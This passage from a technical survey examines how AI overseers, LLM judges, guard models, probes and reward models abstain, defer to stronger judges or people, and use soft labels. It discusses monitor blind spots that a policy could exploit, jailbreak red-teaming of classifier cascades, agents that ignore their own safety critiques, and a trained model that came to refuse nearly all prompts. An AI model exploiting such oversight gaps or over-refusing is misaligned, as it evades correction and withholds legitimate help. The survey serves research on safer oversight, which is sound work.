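SCOPE met the target, but sometimes left most cases undecided. On MT-Bench, the two judges make errors at similar rates, yet the larger one could decide more than twice as many cases, probably because its entropy scores better separate right judgments from wrong ones. With a 5% target, coverage on MT-Bench fell to 1.8% for the small judge and 7.2% for the large one. On the harder JudgeBench, the small judge could decide only 2.3% of cases even with a 10% target.

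Badshah and colleagues also report that SCOPE accepts up to 2.4 times as many judgments as a simpler method, which sets its threshold to just meet the target on the labelled cases. But the simpler method used confidence from a single order, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from querying both orders and how much from the calibration rule.

### What the guarantee covers

The paper's mathematical guarantee of the 10% limit assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the labelled cases together with future ones would not change the probability of any result. Independent samples from the same source meet this condition. When the researchers calibrated Qwen2.5-32B as a judge on RewardBench and tested it on the harder Chatbot Arena, the assumption failed and the error rate reached 20.3%. Calibrating on MT-Bench and testing on the easier RewardBench gave an error rate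 of only 3.5%, but many needless abstentions. The assumption is also less likely to hold in reinforcement learning, because the policy's outputs keep changing after the developer has set the threshold.

The proof is also weak where it treats a new case as interchangeable with the labelled ones even after the labelled ones have been used to set the threshold. A threshold chosen to suit the labelled cases will tend to perform better on them than on new ones, so the measured error rates are better evidence for SCOPE than the theorem is.

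The guarantee applies to the average error rate over many possible calibration sets, but a developer normally has only one. In a test with Skywork-Critic, a model built for judging, the error rate on MT-Bench averaged 9.8% across splits, with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points, so it must have exceeded 10% on many of them.

Mistakes in the labels mostly reduce coverage. When the researchers flipped 10% of the calibration labels at random, the small judge's coverage on MT-Bench dropped from 24.8% to 1.5%, and its error rate also fell. Systematic mistakes might be more harmful, since a judge that shares its labellers' bias would appear more accurate than it is.

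A more basic limitation is that the researchers removed every comparison that people had called a tie. The results therefore don't show whether a judge abstains when both answers are equally good, which is the clearest kind of aleatoric uncertainty in this task.

In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, the same researchers (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested a variant with a stricter guarantee and a second chance before abstaining. Judges decided whether single answers to factual questions were correct. The researchers accepted a threshold only if a standard statistical bound put the true error rate below the target with 95% confidence. For a 10% target and 500 accepted judgments, this allows about 38 errors, compared with 49 under SCOPE.

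If the judge is too uncertain, the system searches the web for the question, adds the top three results to the judge's prompt and asks again. The judge abstains only if its uncertainty then exceeds a separate threshold. With a 20% error target, the search raised the coverage of a judge with 8 billion parameters from 7% to 82% on the NQ-Open question set. The coverage of a judge half that size rose only from 1% to 14%. The search also made judges more uncertain in 14–29% of cases.

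The paper notes that a judge that needed the search may have known enough to decide, but with confidence below the threshold. The 95% guarantee applies only to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance. The main method searches through many pairs on the same labelled data, which calls for a stricter bound, and the paper reports that version separately.

Developers can use the software library MAPIE instead of building all this themselves. Its worked example, *Risk Control for LLM as a Judge with Abstention*, shows how to set lower and upper thresholds for a judge that looks for made-up answers.

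### Offering the judge a third answer

A developer can also let a language-model judge answer "unclear" without using scores. Han, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative*, tested this with a judge that reviews an AI agent's planned actions, such as refunds and order changes, before the agent carries them out. They made pairs of plans, one clean and one faulty, that were identical except for one action, which was wrong in the faulty plan. The judge, Llama-3.3-70B, could accept a plan, reject it or defer. Nobody else reviewed the deferred cases, so deferring amounted to abstaining.

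The researchers varied how many actions the judge reviewed at once. In a longer review, more of the actions haven't run yet, so the judge sees fewer of their results. The table shows the outcome for a simulated retail service, with 200 faulty plans and 31 clean ones at each length.

| Actions per review | Clean plans deferred | Faulty plans deferred | J on decided plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0.58 |
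| 2 | 6.5% | 19.5% | 0.62 |
| 3 | 32.3% | 33.0% | 0.61 |
| 5 | 45.2% | 41.5% | 0.31 |
| 8 | 61.3% | 38.0% | 0.18 |

The judge deferred more plans, nearly always giving missing observations as the reason, but its verdicts on the rest still got worse. With eight actions, it decided only 12 of the 31 clean plans and wrongly rejected 9 of those. It would have stayed accurate on the plans it decided if it had deferred the plans it was likely to misjudge. In AppWorld, a second simulated environment, the judge deferred at most 29% of either kind of plan, and J on the decided plans stayed between 0.38 and 0.50 with no clear trend.

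An earlier run that allowed only "accept" and "reject" had a J of 0.04 on eight-action retail plans, so the option to defer may have helped a little. But the new prompt also changed the results for single actions, where the judge never deferred, and Han and colleagues warn against comparing the two runs directly.

Judges can also abstain too rarely. *Cherry-pick Override* describes judges that confidently pick a side when some of the evidence supports a claim and some refutes it, even though their instructions allow them to withhold a verdict. No confidence threshold can catch this error, because the judge's confidence does not reflect the conflict.

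### Uneven effects across groups

Abstention can also make an overseer less accurate on some kinds of cases even as its overall accuracy improves. Suppose an overseer judges 100 outputs in a dialect it handles badly and gets 60 right. It gets 35 right of the 50 it is unsure about, and 25 right of the 50 it is confident about. If it abstains whenever it is unsure, its accuracy on the dialect outputs it still judges falls from 60% to 50%.

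Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in real classifiers. They used five datasets in which a misleading cue usually matches the right label, and looked at the groups for which it doesn't. In one dataset of chest X-rays, many patients with fluid around the lungs already had a chest tube. A classifier could learn to look for the tube and miss the untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

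Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the classifiers abstained more. But on photographs labelled by hair colour, accuracy fell steadily for the group with the lowest accuracy. On X-rays, bird photographs and online comments labelled for toxicity, that group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other, every group gained, but unequally. When the classifier decided only half the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the lowest group and from 77% to 95% for the next lowest.

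The worst-served groups had unusually many confident errors, which abstention leaves in place. A training method that evens out accuracy between groups before any abstention shrank the gaps, but it requires knowing each training example's group. The tested models were image classifiers and an early language model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current overseers. The same problem could still affect them, since it requires only confident errors that cluster in one kind of case. Measuring coverage and selective risk separately for each language or type of content would reveal it.

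### A middle label that developers can interpret

Some overseers give unclear cases a separate label. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes openly available guard models that label prompts and replies "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial". The "controversial" label is for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on which safety policy applies.

People had labelled few examples as controversial, so the team produced the label from disagreements between models. They split the training data in half and trained two classifiers on one half, making one stricter than the other by giving them different shares of safe and unsafe examples. They then labelled cases in the other half "controversial" if the two classifiers disagreed about them, and repeated the process with the halves swapped. The label in effect marks cases whose verdict depends on how strict a developer chooses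 to be, though some may just be cases on which both classifiers were unreliable.

Developers choose whether cases labeled controversial are treated as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The table compares F1 scores for a 4-billion-parameter version with and without the label.

| Test set | No middle label | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis | 86.1 | 90.9 | 75.3 |
| ToxicChat | 71.1 | 66.2 | 80.9 |
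| OpenAI Moderation | 70.2 | 67.9 | 80.2 |

Compared with having no middle label, the right mode improved the score on all three test sets and the wrong one lowered it. Aegis is labeled more strictly than the other two sets, so the same controversial prompts count as unsafe there and safe elsewhere. The report's headline averages use the better mode for each set. A developer can match those averages only by knowing in advance which policy applies.

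### Every abstention needs a default

Even without a verdict, something has to happen to the output. The pipeline can pass it, block it or, in training, drop it from the update. (Sending it to another judge only postpones the choice, since that judge may abstain too.)

If the default is to pass or block, abstention changes nothing about the training signal. In the invented example, passing every undecided output gives the same rewards as a single threshold at 0.8, and flagging them gives the same rewards as a threshold at 0.2. The difference between the two defaults follows a simple rule:

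J if undecided cases are flagged − J if they are passed = abstention rate on bad outputs − abstention rate on good ones

The overseer abstains on 40% of bad outputs and about 7% of good ones, so flagging the outputs it abstains on raises J by 0.33. An abstention is weak evidence that an output is bad, and passing these outputs by default ignores that evidence.

A default for deferred cases that works on short reviews can be wrong for long ones. In the retail test by Han and colleagues, the judge deferred more often on faulty plans than on clean ones when it reviewed two actions, so rejecting the deferred plans gives a higher J (about 0.62) than accepting them (0.49). When it reviewed eight actions, it deferred more often on clean plans, so accepting them gives a higher J (0.29) than rejecting them (0.05).

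Training on a default can also change the policy in ways that a fixed set of test cases cannot show. Qwen Team used Qwen3Guard to train a small language model with a reward of 1 for safe responses and 0 for anything else, so "controversial" counted the same as "unsafe". On a test set made up mostly of harmful prompts, the model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. With a different reward that also counted helpfulness and penalized refusals, the rate was 5.3%. A separate judge rated 47.5% of responses safe before training, 99.7% with the first reward and 86.5% with the second. The strict default may have encouraged refusals, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect, because refusing every prompt would also have earned full reward if only "unsafe" responses had scored 0.

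Defaults also matter when an overseer gives a verdict that the rest of the system can't interpret. Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, studied agents that write a safety critique of their own plans. All five agent frameworks Wang examined recorded the critique and carried on regardless, so every plan passed by default. Wang then compared several controllers, programs that read the critique and either halt the agent or let it continue. When critiques were hedged, contradictory or badly formatted, a controller with fixed rules let 15.0% of attacks through. A language model with suitable instructions let through 2.6%, and one that Wang trained for the task let through 0.7%.

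The trained controller did this partly by halting when in doubt. When critiques were unclear about which part of the plan they applied to, it stopped every attack but also every harmless task, while the untrained model missed 3% of attacks and stopped no harmless tasks. Wang's training rewards were +10 for a correct halt, −10 for a missed halt, +5 for correctly continuing and −3 for a needless halt. Under those rewards, halting is better when the chance of an attack exceeds 8/28, or about 29%, so the controller should halt if an attack and a false alarm seem equally likely.

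## Deferral: sending unclear cases to a stronger judge or a person

When an overseer defers a case, a second judge's verdict replaces its own. Suppose a reviewer checks the 100 outputs in the middle band of the invented example and is right 90% of the time, on good and bad outputs alike. The reviewer misses 4 of the 40 bad outputs and wrongly flags 6 of the 60 good ones. Those 10 errors, added to the 20 in the other two bands, make 30 errors in 1,000 outputs.

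| Treatment of the middle band | Reviews | Errors | J | J/σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all | 0 | 6.0% | 0.44 | 2.04 |
| Flag all | 0 | 8.0% | 0.78 | 2.18 |
| Reviewer decides | 100 | 3.0% | 0.80 | 2.76 |

The reviews cut the error rate by at least half, but J is barely higher than if the overseer flagged the whole band without any reviews. If the reviewer were less than about 86% accurate, J would be lower than that baseline. The gain is larger in standard GRPO, where the gap is J/σ and the reviewer needs to be right only about 58% of the time to beat flagging the whole band.

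### Choosing which cases to defer

The obvious policy is to defer the cases with the lowest confidence, but this ignores how well the second judge would do on them. The best rule compares the two judges, as Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove. Let q₁(*x*) and q₂(*x*) be the probabilities that the first and second judges are right about case *x*, and let *c* be the cost of a second opinion, on a scale where an error costs 1. The system should defer if:

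q₂(*x*) − q₁(*x*) > *c*

Suppose the reviewer is 90% accurate in every band. In the low band, the overseer passes everything and is right 98.2% of the time, so reviews would lower accuracy. The reviewer would catch 13 or 14 of the 15 bad outputs but wrongly flag about 84 good ones. In the high band, the overseer is also right 90% of the time, so reviews would gain nothing on average. In the middle band, passing everything is right only 60% of the time, so reviews would raise accuracy by 30 percentage points. Ten reviews there would prevent three errors on average, so deferral is worthwhile if preventing three errors is worth more than the effort of ten reviews.

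Deferring the cases where the first judge is least confident works if the second judge is equally reliable on all cases. Jitkrittum and colleagues describe three situations where this can fail: the second judge is a specialist, some labels are so noisy that neither judge can predict them, or the cases have changed since training and the first judge's confidence no longer tracks its accuracy as it did. For example, both judges might have a 55% chance of being right about a borderline joke, while on a technical question the first has a 75% chance and the second 95%. A rule based on the first judge's confidence would defer the joke first, even though deferral improves accuracy only on the technical question.

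In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) call the alternative "learning to defer". They imagine a model that is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment, paired with a doctor who is even worse at it. The model should decide these cases itself, even though its predictions are uncertain. They also show that abstention with a fixed penalty, as in Chow's rule, is the special case where the second judge has the same expected loss on every case.

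Their experiments used simulated decision-makers. In one, a model predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend, and could defer to a decision-maker with extra information. The researchers flipped this decision-maker's predictions for younger defendants 30% of the time, which left it less accurate overall than the model. The best combination of the two still outperformed either alone, because the model learned to defer more often on older defendants. Two thresholds on the model's score could not have achieved this, since the score doesn't reveal a defendant's age. Similarly, a probe that defers on its score alone can't adjust for a second judge that is weak in a particular language.

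The first judge can also adapt what it learns to the second. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, add "defer" to the classifier's possible answers and train it with this loss:

loss = −log *p*(correct label) − *e* × log *p*(defer)

Here *e* is 1 if the expert got the training example right and 0 otherwise, so the classifier learns to defer where the expert does well. A classifier that fully minimizes this loss provably follows the best deferral rule when second opinions are free. The method particularly suits small classifiers. In the paper's illustration, a linear classifier that has to handle two groups of cases classifies neither well. If the expert already handles the larger group, the classifier can defer those cases and concentrate on the smaller one. To use the method, developers need the expert's verdicts on a sample of training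 examples.

### Deferral inside reinforcement learning

Xu and colleagues used deferral to supply rewards during training. Their first judge was a reward model built from Llama-3.1-8B and trained on 6,766 human comparisons of answers. The second was DeepSeek-R1, which was more accurate but much slower.

Most reward models score each answer separately, but this one reads two answers together and estimates the difference in quality. The researchers chose this design because comparisons between answers don't fully determine each answer's score. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change how the answers compare, so two equally good reward models can give very different scores, and their disagreement would look like uncertainty.

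For each pair, the reward model produces a raw difference *g* and an uncertainty *u*:

*u* = √(1 + 10*v*)

*d* = *g* / *u*

The variance *v* is small for pairs that resemble the training data and larger for unfamiliar ones. Dividing by *u* therefore moves the estimated difference *d* towards zero for unfamiliar pairs.

If *u* is above a chosen threshold, DeepSeek-R1 compares the answers instead. The pipeline sets *d* to +2 if DeepSeek-R1 picks the first answer, −2 if it picks the second and 0 for a tie. A *d* of +2 corresponds to an 88% chance that the first answer is better, and the pipeline uses these fixed values however confident the judge is.

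The rule ignores *g* because Xu and colleagues want to route only pairs with high epistemic uncertainty, which a high *u* indicates. When *g* is near zero but *u* is low, the reward model was trained on similar pairs and people's preferences were probably split, so a stronger judge would add little. This reasoning is plausible, but they compared their rule only with random routing, so the results don't show that it beats routing the pairs with *d* closest to zero.

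The differences then feed into RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each rollout with the others in its group but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With *K* rollouts per prompt, the advantage of rollout *i* is its average difference from the others:

Aᵢ = (sum of dᵢⱼ over the other rollouts *j*) / (*K* − 1)

Suppose the first of four rollouts differs from the others by 0.5, 1.0 and −0.3, which average to an advantage of 0.4. If the reward model's uncertainty is high for the comparison between the first and fourth rollouts, and DeepSeek-R1 judges the first better, the −0.3 becomes +2 and the first rollout's advantage rises to 1.17. The fourth's falls by the same 0.77. A mistaken verdict on one pair distorts only those two advantages, not the whole group's as a mistaken flag does in GRPO.

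The researchers first tested the system on two benchmarks, where the task is to identify the better answer in each pair.

| Benchmark | Pairs routed | Routed by uncertainty | Routed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% |
| RewardBench | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% |
| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
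| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| RM-Bench | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |

DeepSeek-R1 alone scored 92.3% and 88.1%. On RewardBench, routing about a quarter of the pairs by uncertainty therefore gave two-thirds of the gain from routing them all. Uncertain pairs took longer to judge, so uncertainty routing took more time than random routing for the same number of calls. But at an equal running time of about 540 seconds, uncertainty routing still scored higher on RewardBench, with 90.6% against 89.1% for random routing.

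RewardBench's safety questions were an exception. Routing 42.5% of all pairs by uncertainty raised accuracy on these questions only from 89.4% to 90.0%, while random routing raised it to 91.6%. This is probably because the reward model made many of its safety mistakes on pairs with a low *u*, which the rule never sent to DeepSeek-R1.

The gains were smaller when the researchers trained a policy with these rewards. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended questions, the policy's win rate against an older GPT-4 model was 28.1% without routing. It rose to 29.8% when DeepSeek-R1 judged the most uncertain 18.3% of pairs, and to 28.5% when it judged a similar number of random pairs. The confidence intervals extend about two points either way, so they overlap. Uncertainty routing beat random routing at all three thresholds on Arena-Hard and on AlpacaEval, a similar test. On a third test, MT-Bench, the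 best random run tied with the best uncertainty run. I think the evidence that uncertainty routing improves policies is weak, and much weaker than the evidence that it improves verdicts.

### A cascade that can still abstain

A cascade is a series of judges, usually ordered from cheapest to most expensive, in which each judge passes its unclear cases to the next. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) built one from Mistral-7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, three older language models. The models compared pairs of answers, and the system abstained if even GPT-4's confidence was too low.

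To estimate confidence, the researchers gave a judge a few examples of one person's choices and asked it to predict that person's verdict on the new pair. They repeated this with up to five sets of examples and averaged the probabilities, so confidence is low when the simulated people disagree. On one benchmark, this reduced the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy from 22 percentage points to 10.

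A developer chooses a target, such as 85% agreement with people on decided cases, and an acceptable chance of missing it, here 10%. The system calibrates a threshold for each judge on about 500 human-labelled comparisons, using only the cases that earlier judges left undecided. It splits the 10% chance of missing the target equally among the three judges. If all three meet the target on the cases they decide, the cascade does too, because its agreement rate is a weighted average of theirs. The cascade therefore meets the target with at least 90% probability, assuming future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones.

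The researchers repeated each test on 1,000 random splits of the data.

| Task | Target agreement | Coverage | Splits that met the target | Verdicts from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries (TL;DR) | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% | 43.5% |
| Chat answers (Chatbot Arena) | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% | 17.5% |
| Chat answers (Auto-J) | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% | 28.9% |

A simpler version, which trusted any judge whose confidence reached the target, met the target in fewer than 1% of splits on every task.

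The share of verdicts from GPT-4 understates the cascade's cost, because every case on which the system abstains also goes through GPT-4. On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 examined about 48% of all cases. Simulating five people also takes five calls per judge, so this version cost 2.8 times as much as asking GPT-4 once about every case. With one call per judge, the cost fell to about 66% of that baseline, while coverage fell only to 60.9%. With a lower target of 80%, the one-call version decided 77.6% of cases for 21.5% of the baseline cost, and agreed with people slightly more often than GPT-4 did on the full set.

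People disagreed more about the undecided cases. When Jung and colleagues collected more ratings for 600 Chatbot Arena comparisons, an average of 82% of raters sided with the majority on undecided cases and 90% on decided ones. A stronger fourth judge might therefore help less than its overall accuracy suggests.

### Probes as the first judge

Cascades save the most when the first judge costs almost nothing to run. Kramár and colleagues paired a probe that detects cyberattack requests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast language model. The probe's weighted test error was 2.64% and Flash's was 2.04%. The cascade cost roughly a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and had a lower error, though the error bars are wide and overlap.

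The cascade's error rose again when the researchers deferred too many prompts to Flash, probably because the two judges have different strengths. Flash missed 21% of the attacks rewritten as stories, about half the probe's rate, but it wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless security questions, about twice the probe's rate. A deferral rule that uses only the probe's score can't reliably send the stories to Flash and leave the security questions with the probe.

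Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* uses a one-sided cascade. Exchanges with a low probe score pass immediately, while all high-scoring ones go to a second classifier, even if the probe is very confident. This suits a setting where nearly all traffic is harmless, because the probe can raise many false alarms without refusing anyone. However, a harmful exchange with a low score would pass without reaching the second classifier.

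The table compares four versions of the system. People tested each version by trying to find jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. A high-risk jailbreak is one that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
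| One classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In the third system, the small classifier was about a third of the size of the larger classifier and sent about 10% of traffic to it. The small classifier accounted for 77% of the computation because it processed all the traffic. Replacing it with a probe removed most of that computation. The evidence on security is less certain, since the last system's lower rate of jailbreaks is based on a single discovery.

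The final system averages the scores of the probe and the second classifier, expressed as log-odds, with weights of 0.55 and 0.45, rather than letting the second classifier overrule the probe. Averaging helps most when two judges make different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, the scores of the probe and a language-model classifier were less correlated than those of two language-model classifiers, even though all three were trained on similar data.

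### People as the second judge

A human reviewer can improve an automated overseer without being more accurate overall. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), tested this on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. An AI rater searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate, repeating this 50 times per sentence. Its confidence was the share of valid attempts that agreed with the most common verdict. If its confidence was 62% or lower, people decided by majority vote instead.

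| Method | Accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 60.5% | 87.7% |
| People alone | 71.3% | 80.6% |
| AI, with people on the 280 | 71.3% | 89.3% |
| AI, with people who saw its evidence on the 280 | 84.5% | 91.3% |

People were seven points less accurate than the AI overall but eleven points more accurate on the sentences it was unsure about. The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold for its high accuracy on these same sentences.

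They also tested what to show the reviewers. Search results and quotations from sources raised individual accuracy by about four points, to 73.3%. This evidence helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Showing the AI's verdict together with its reasoning helped more when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate when it was wrong. A reviewer who sees the AI's verdict may repeat its mistakes instead of giving an independent second opinion.

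The jump from 71.3% to 84.5% in the table probably overstates the value of the evidence, because the second group rated the sentences later and could include people who had practised in earlier rounds. By a third round, individual accuracy on the full set without assistance had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. In that round, the evidence made no significant difference, and showing reviewers the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy. So an estimate of how much more accurate a reviewer is than the overseer can go out of date as the reviewer learns.

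### Limited capacity and delay

Human review is slow. In the round with evidence, Jain and colleagues got 14.8 ratings per hour of paid work and used about six ratings per sentence, so each sentence took roughly 26 minutes of work. At that pace, a single human rating for each of the 21,363 comparisons that Xu and colleagues sent to DeepSeek-R1 in one run would take about 1,440 hours, although comparing two answers may be quicker than checking a fact.

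Automated judges have limited capacity too. The DeepSeek-R1 service accepted 200 requests a minute, and each training batch in that experiment produced between 92 and 276 requests, depending on the threshold. Running the requests in parallel with other work hid some of the delay. In a live chat, a person can't check a reply before an impatient user gives up, so human review is more practical for decisions that can wait, such as whether to suspend an account.

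When capacity is limited, the system should defer the cases with the largest expected gain first. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that capping the share of deferred cases is equivalent to raising the cost *c* in their rule until few enough cases qualify. The remaining cases still need a default decision. If the invented reviewer can check only a random half of the middle band, passing the rest gives 45 errors and a J of 0.62, while flagging the rest gives 55 errors and a J of 0.79.

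Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting the threshold during training to keep requests within the limit. This prevents a backlog, but it could fail when the judge is most needed. If the policy starts producing unfamiliar outputs, uncertainty rises on many pairs at once. The threshold then has to rise too, so the reward model decides pairs it would earlier have deferred.

### Mistakes that a second judge doesn't correct

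Two judges can make the same kinds of mistakes. The hypothetical reviewer misses 4 of the 40 bad outputs in the middle band. If all four use a persuasive style that also confused the overseer, the error is systematic and the policy can exploit it, but the reviewer's 90% accuracy doesn't show this. Developers therefore need to know how often the judges are wrong about the same kinds of cases, as well as how often each is wrong.

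Deferral also leaves the first judge's confident mistakes in place, such as the 20 errors outside the middle band in the invented example. In Jain and colleagues' data, about 125 of the AI rater's roughly 236 errors were on sentences it was confident about, so people never saw them. Even if people had judged the 280 sentences it was not confident about perfectly, overall accuracy would have risen only to about 93.5%.

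Confident mistakes can also cluster in one type of case. Two of the simpler probes that Kramár and colleagues tested missed 88% and 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed only 6%. In a cascade, however, Flash would receive these attacks only if the probe's scores fell in the middle band. Developers can look for such gaps by also sending the second judge a random sample of the cases that the first judge scores outside that band.

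## Soft labels and down-weighting

Deferral only works if a better judge is available. Without one, a developer can still record the uncertainty about a case as a number and use it in training. The number can serve as a soft label when training the overseer, such as 0.6 instead of a hard label of 1, or as a weight that makes an uncertain rollout count for less when training the policy.

### What a majority label hides from a reward model

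For a pair of answers, A and B, a standard Bradley–Terry reward model turns the margin *m* (A's score minus B's) into a probability *q* that A is better:

*q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*m*))

If the label names A as the winner, the loss is −log *q*. It keeps falling as the margin grows, so training always pushes the two scores further apart. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that this loss gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same hard label. The soft-label version uses the share *p* of raters who prefer A:

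loss = −[*p* log *q* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *q*)]

This loss is smallest when *q* equals *p*, which means a margin of 0.04 for a 51% preference and 4.6 for a 99% one.

Suppose 51 of 100 raters prefer A and the reward model's current margin is 1, so *q* is 0.73. With a hard label, the loss is 0.31 and the push on the margin is 1 − *q*, or 0.27, so training widens the margin. With a soft label, the loss is 0.80 and the push is *p* − *q*, or −0.22, so training narrows it. If 99 raters preferred A, the push would be 0.27 with the hard label and 0.26 with the soft one.

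The developer loses the information by rounding the votes, not by using this loss. Training on all 100 votes as separate hard-labelled examples gives the soft-label loss on average. Hahami and colleagues suggest another remedy, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between *q* and *p* and has the same minimum.

A small margin can mean either that the answers are nearly identical or that they are very different and people disagree about which is better. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases with a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each answer. Comparisons alone can't determine both, because a gap of 1 between two means with standard deviations of 1 implies the same 76% preference as a gap of 2 with standard deviations of 2. Fang and colleagues therefore add two rough labels per answer, which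 record whether it meets a low and a high standard of quality, and prove that these labels determine both the mean and the variance. The labels come from other reward models or language-model judges, so the predicted variance is only as reliable as those overseers.

### Clamped probabilities in *Constitutional AI*

Soft labels can come from a single model instead of a panel of raters. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), an Anthropic paper on replacing human harmlessness labels with a model's judgments, a language model read two answers and a written principle and chose the less harmful answer. The researchers used the probability it gave to each choice as a soft label for training a reward model. They report much better results than with hard labels, and suspect this is because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

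That changed when the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing. Its reasoning usually led to one answer, so the probabilities that followed were close to 0 or 1 and poorly calibrated. Policies trained on the resulting rewards gave more extreme responses. The researchers then clamped the probabilities, moving any value outside a set range to the nearest limit. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly and 40% to 60% helped more, so they used the latter. The paper describes these differences only qualitatively.

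Clamping does not recover the lost information about uncertainty. If nearly every probability is close to 0 or 1, nearly every clamped label is 0.4 or 0.6, whether the case was ambiguous or obvious. The benefit more likely came from the smaller target margin, which is 4.6 for a label of 0.99 but only 0.4 for a label of 0.6.

### When the policy learns directly from the labels

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It uses the same loss, but the margin comes from the policy itself:

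*m* = β × [log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − log(π(B) / π_ref(B))]

Here π(A) is the probability that the policy produces answer A, π_ref(A) is the probability of A under a copy of the policy frozen before training, and β sets the scale. A wrong label now affects the policy directly.

Conservative DPO, which Mitchell proposed in 2023, assumes that a share ε of labels are reversed and gives every winner a soft label of 1 − ε. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) connects this to label smoothing, an older technique that keeps classifiers from fitting noisy labels too closely. The same paper proposes a different correction, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes as:

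loss = [(1 − ε) × loss(A wins) − ε × loss(B wins)] / (1 − 2ε)

The two methods respond to noise in opposite ways. For a pair labelled "A wins" with a margin of 1 and an ε of 0.2, ordinary DPO has a push of 0.27. Conservative DPO reduces it to 0.07, whereas robust DPO increases it to 0.60 to compensate for reversed labels. With a fifth of labels reversed, robust DPO's average push for this pair is 0.8 × 0.60 − 0.2 × 1.06 = 0.27, exactly what ordinary DPO would give with correct labels.

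Robust DPO divides by 1 − 2ε, which is the signal gap J of a labeller who reverses a share ε of labels at random. Dividing by J restores the average signal but also makes each wrong label more influential, and the formula is undefined at ε = 0.5, where J is zero.

Both methods apply one value of ε to every pair, so they treat close calls the same as clear ones. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) gives each pair its own *p*, the probability that the favoured answer is better, and multiplies the margin inside the loss by 2*p* − 1. The table compares the push on a pair whose margin is 1.

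| Loss | 51% preference | 99% preference |
|---|---|---|
| Hard label | +0.27 | +0.27 |
| Soft label | −0.22 | +0.26 |
| Geometric averaging | +0.01 | +0.27 |

A soft label changes what the model should learn from a case, while down-weighting changes how much it learns. Geometric averaging is closer to down-weighting, because an evenly matched pair then has little effect on the policy. With a soft label, such a pair pulls the policy back towards treating the two answers alike.

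This difference had a large effect in the paper's experiments. The policy trained with hard labels won 66.2% of comparisons with GPT-4 on a set of everyday planning tasks, while the one with soft labels won 35.7% and the one with geometric averaging won 72.4%. Yet soft labels gave the best average accuracy at predicting which of two answers the judge would prefer. The researchers' explanation is that a policy trained on many mediocre answers can match the preference probabilities well and still have a mediocre answer as its most probable one, which is the answer it usually gives.

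A developer wants accurate probabilities from an overseer, but they don't guarantee that a policy gives good answers. The same language model, PaLM 2-L, supplied the soft labels and judged the results, so the exact win rates deserve some caution.

### Letting the policy question its labels

Newer methods estimate how doubtful each pair's label is during training, without extra ratings. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) divides each pair's weight among three possibilities: the label is right, it is reversed, or the pair is a tie. If the policy margin strongly supports the label, relative to a running average, weight shifts to "right". If it strongly contradicts the label, weight shifts to "reversed". The share for "tie" is largest when the margin is near the average, and the loss for a tie discourages a large margin in either direction. Training starts as ordinary DPO because early margins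 carry little information. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test, PLC-DPO's average win rate against DPO was 60.5%, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method.

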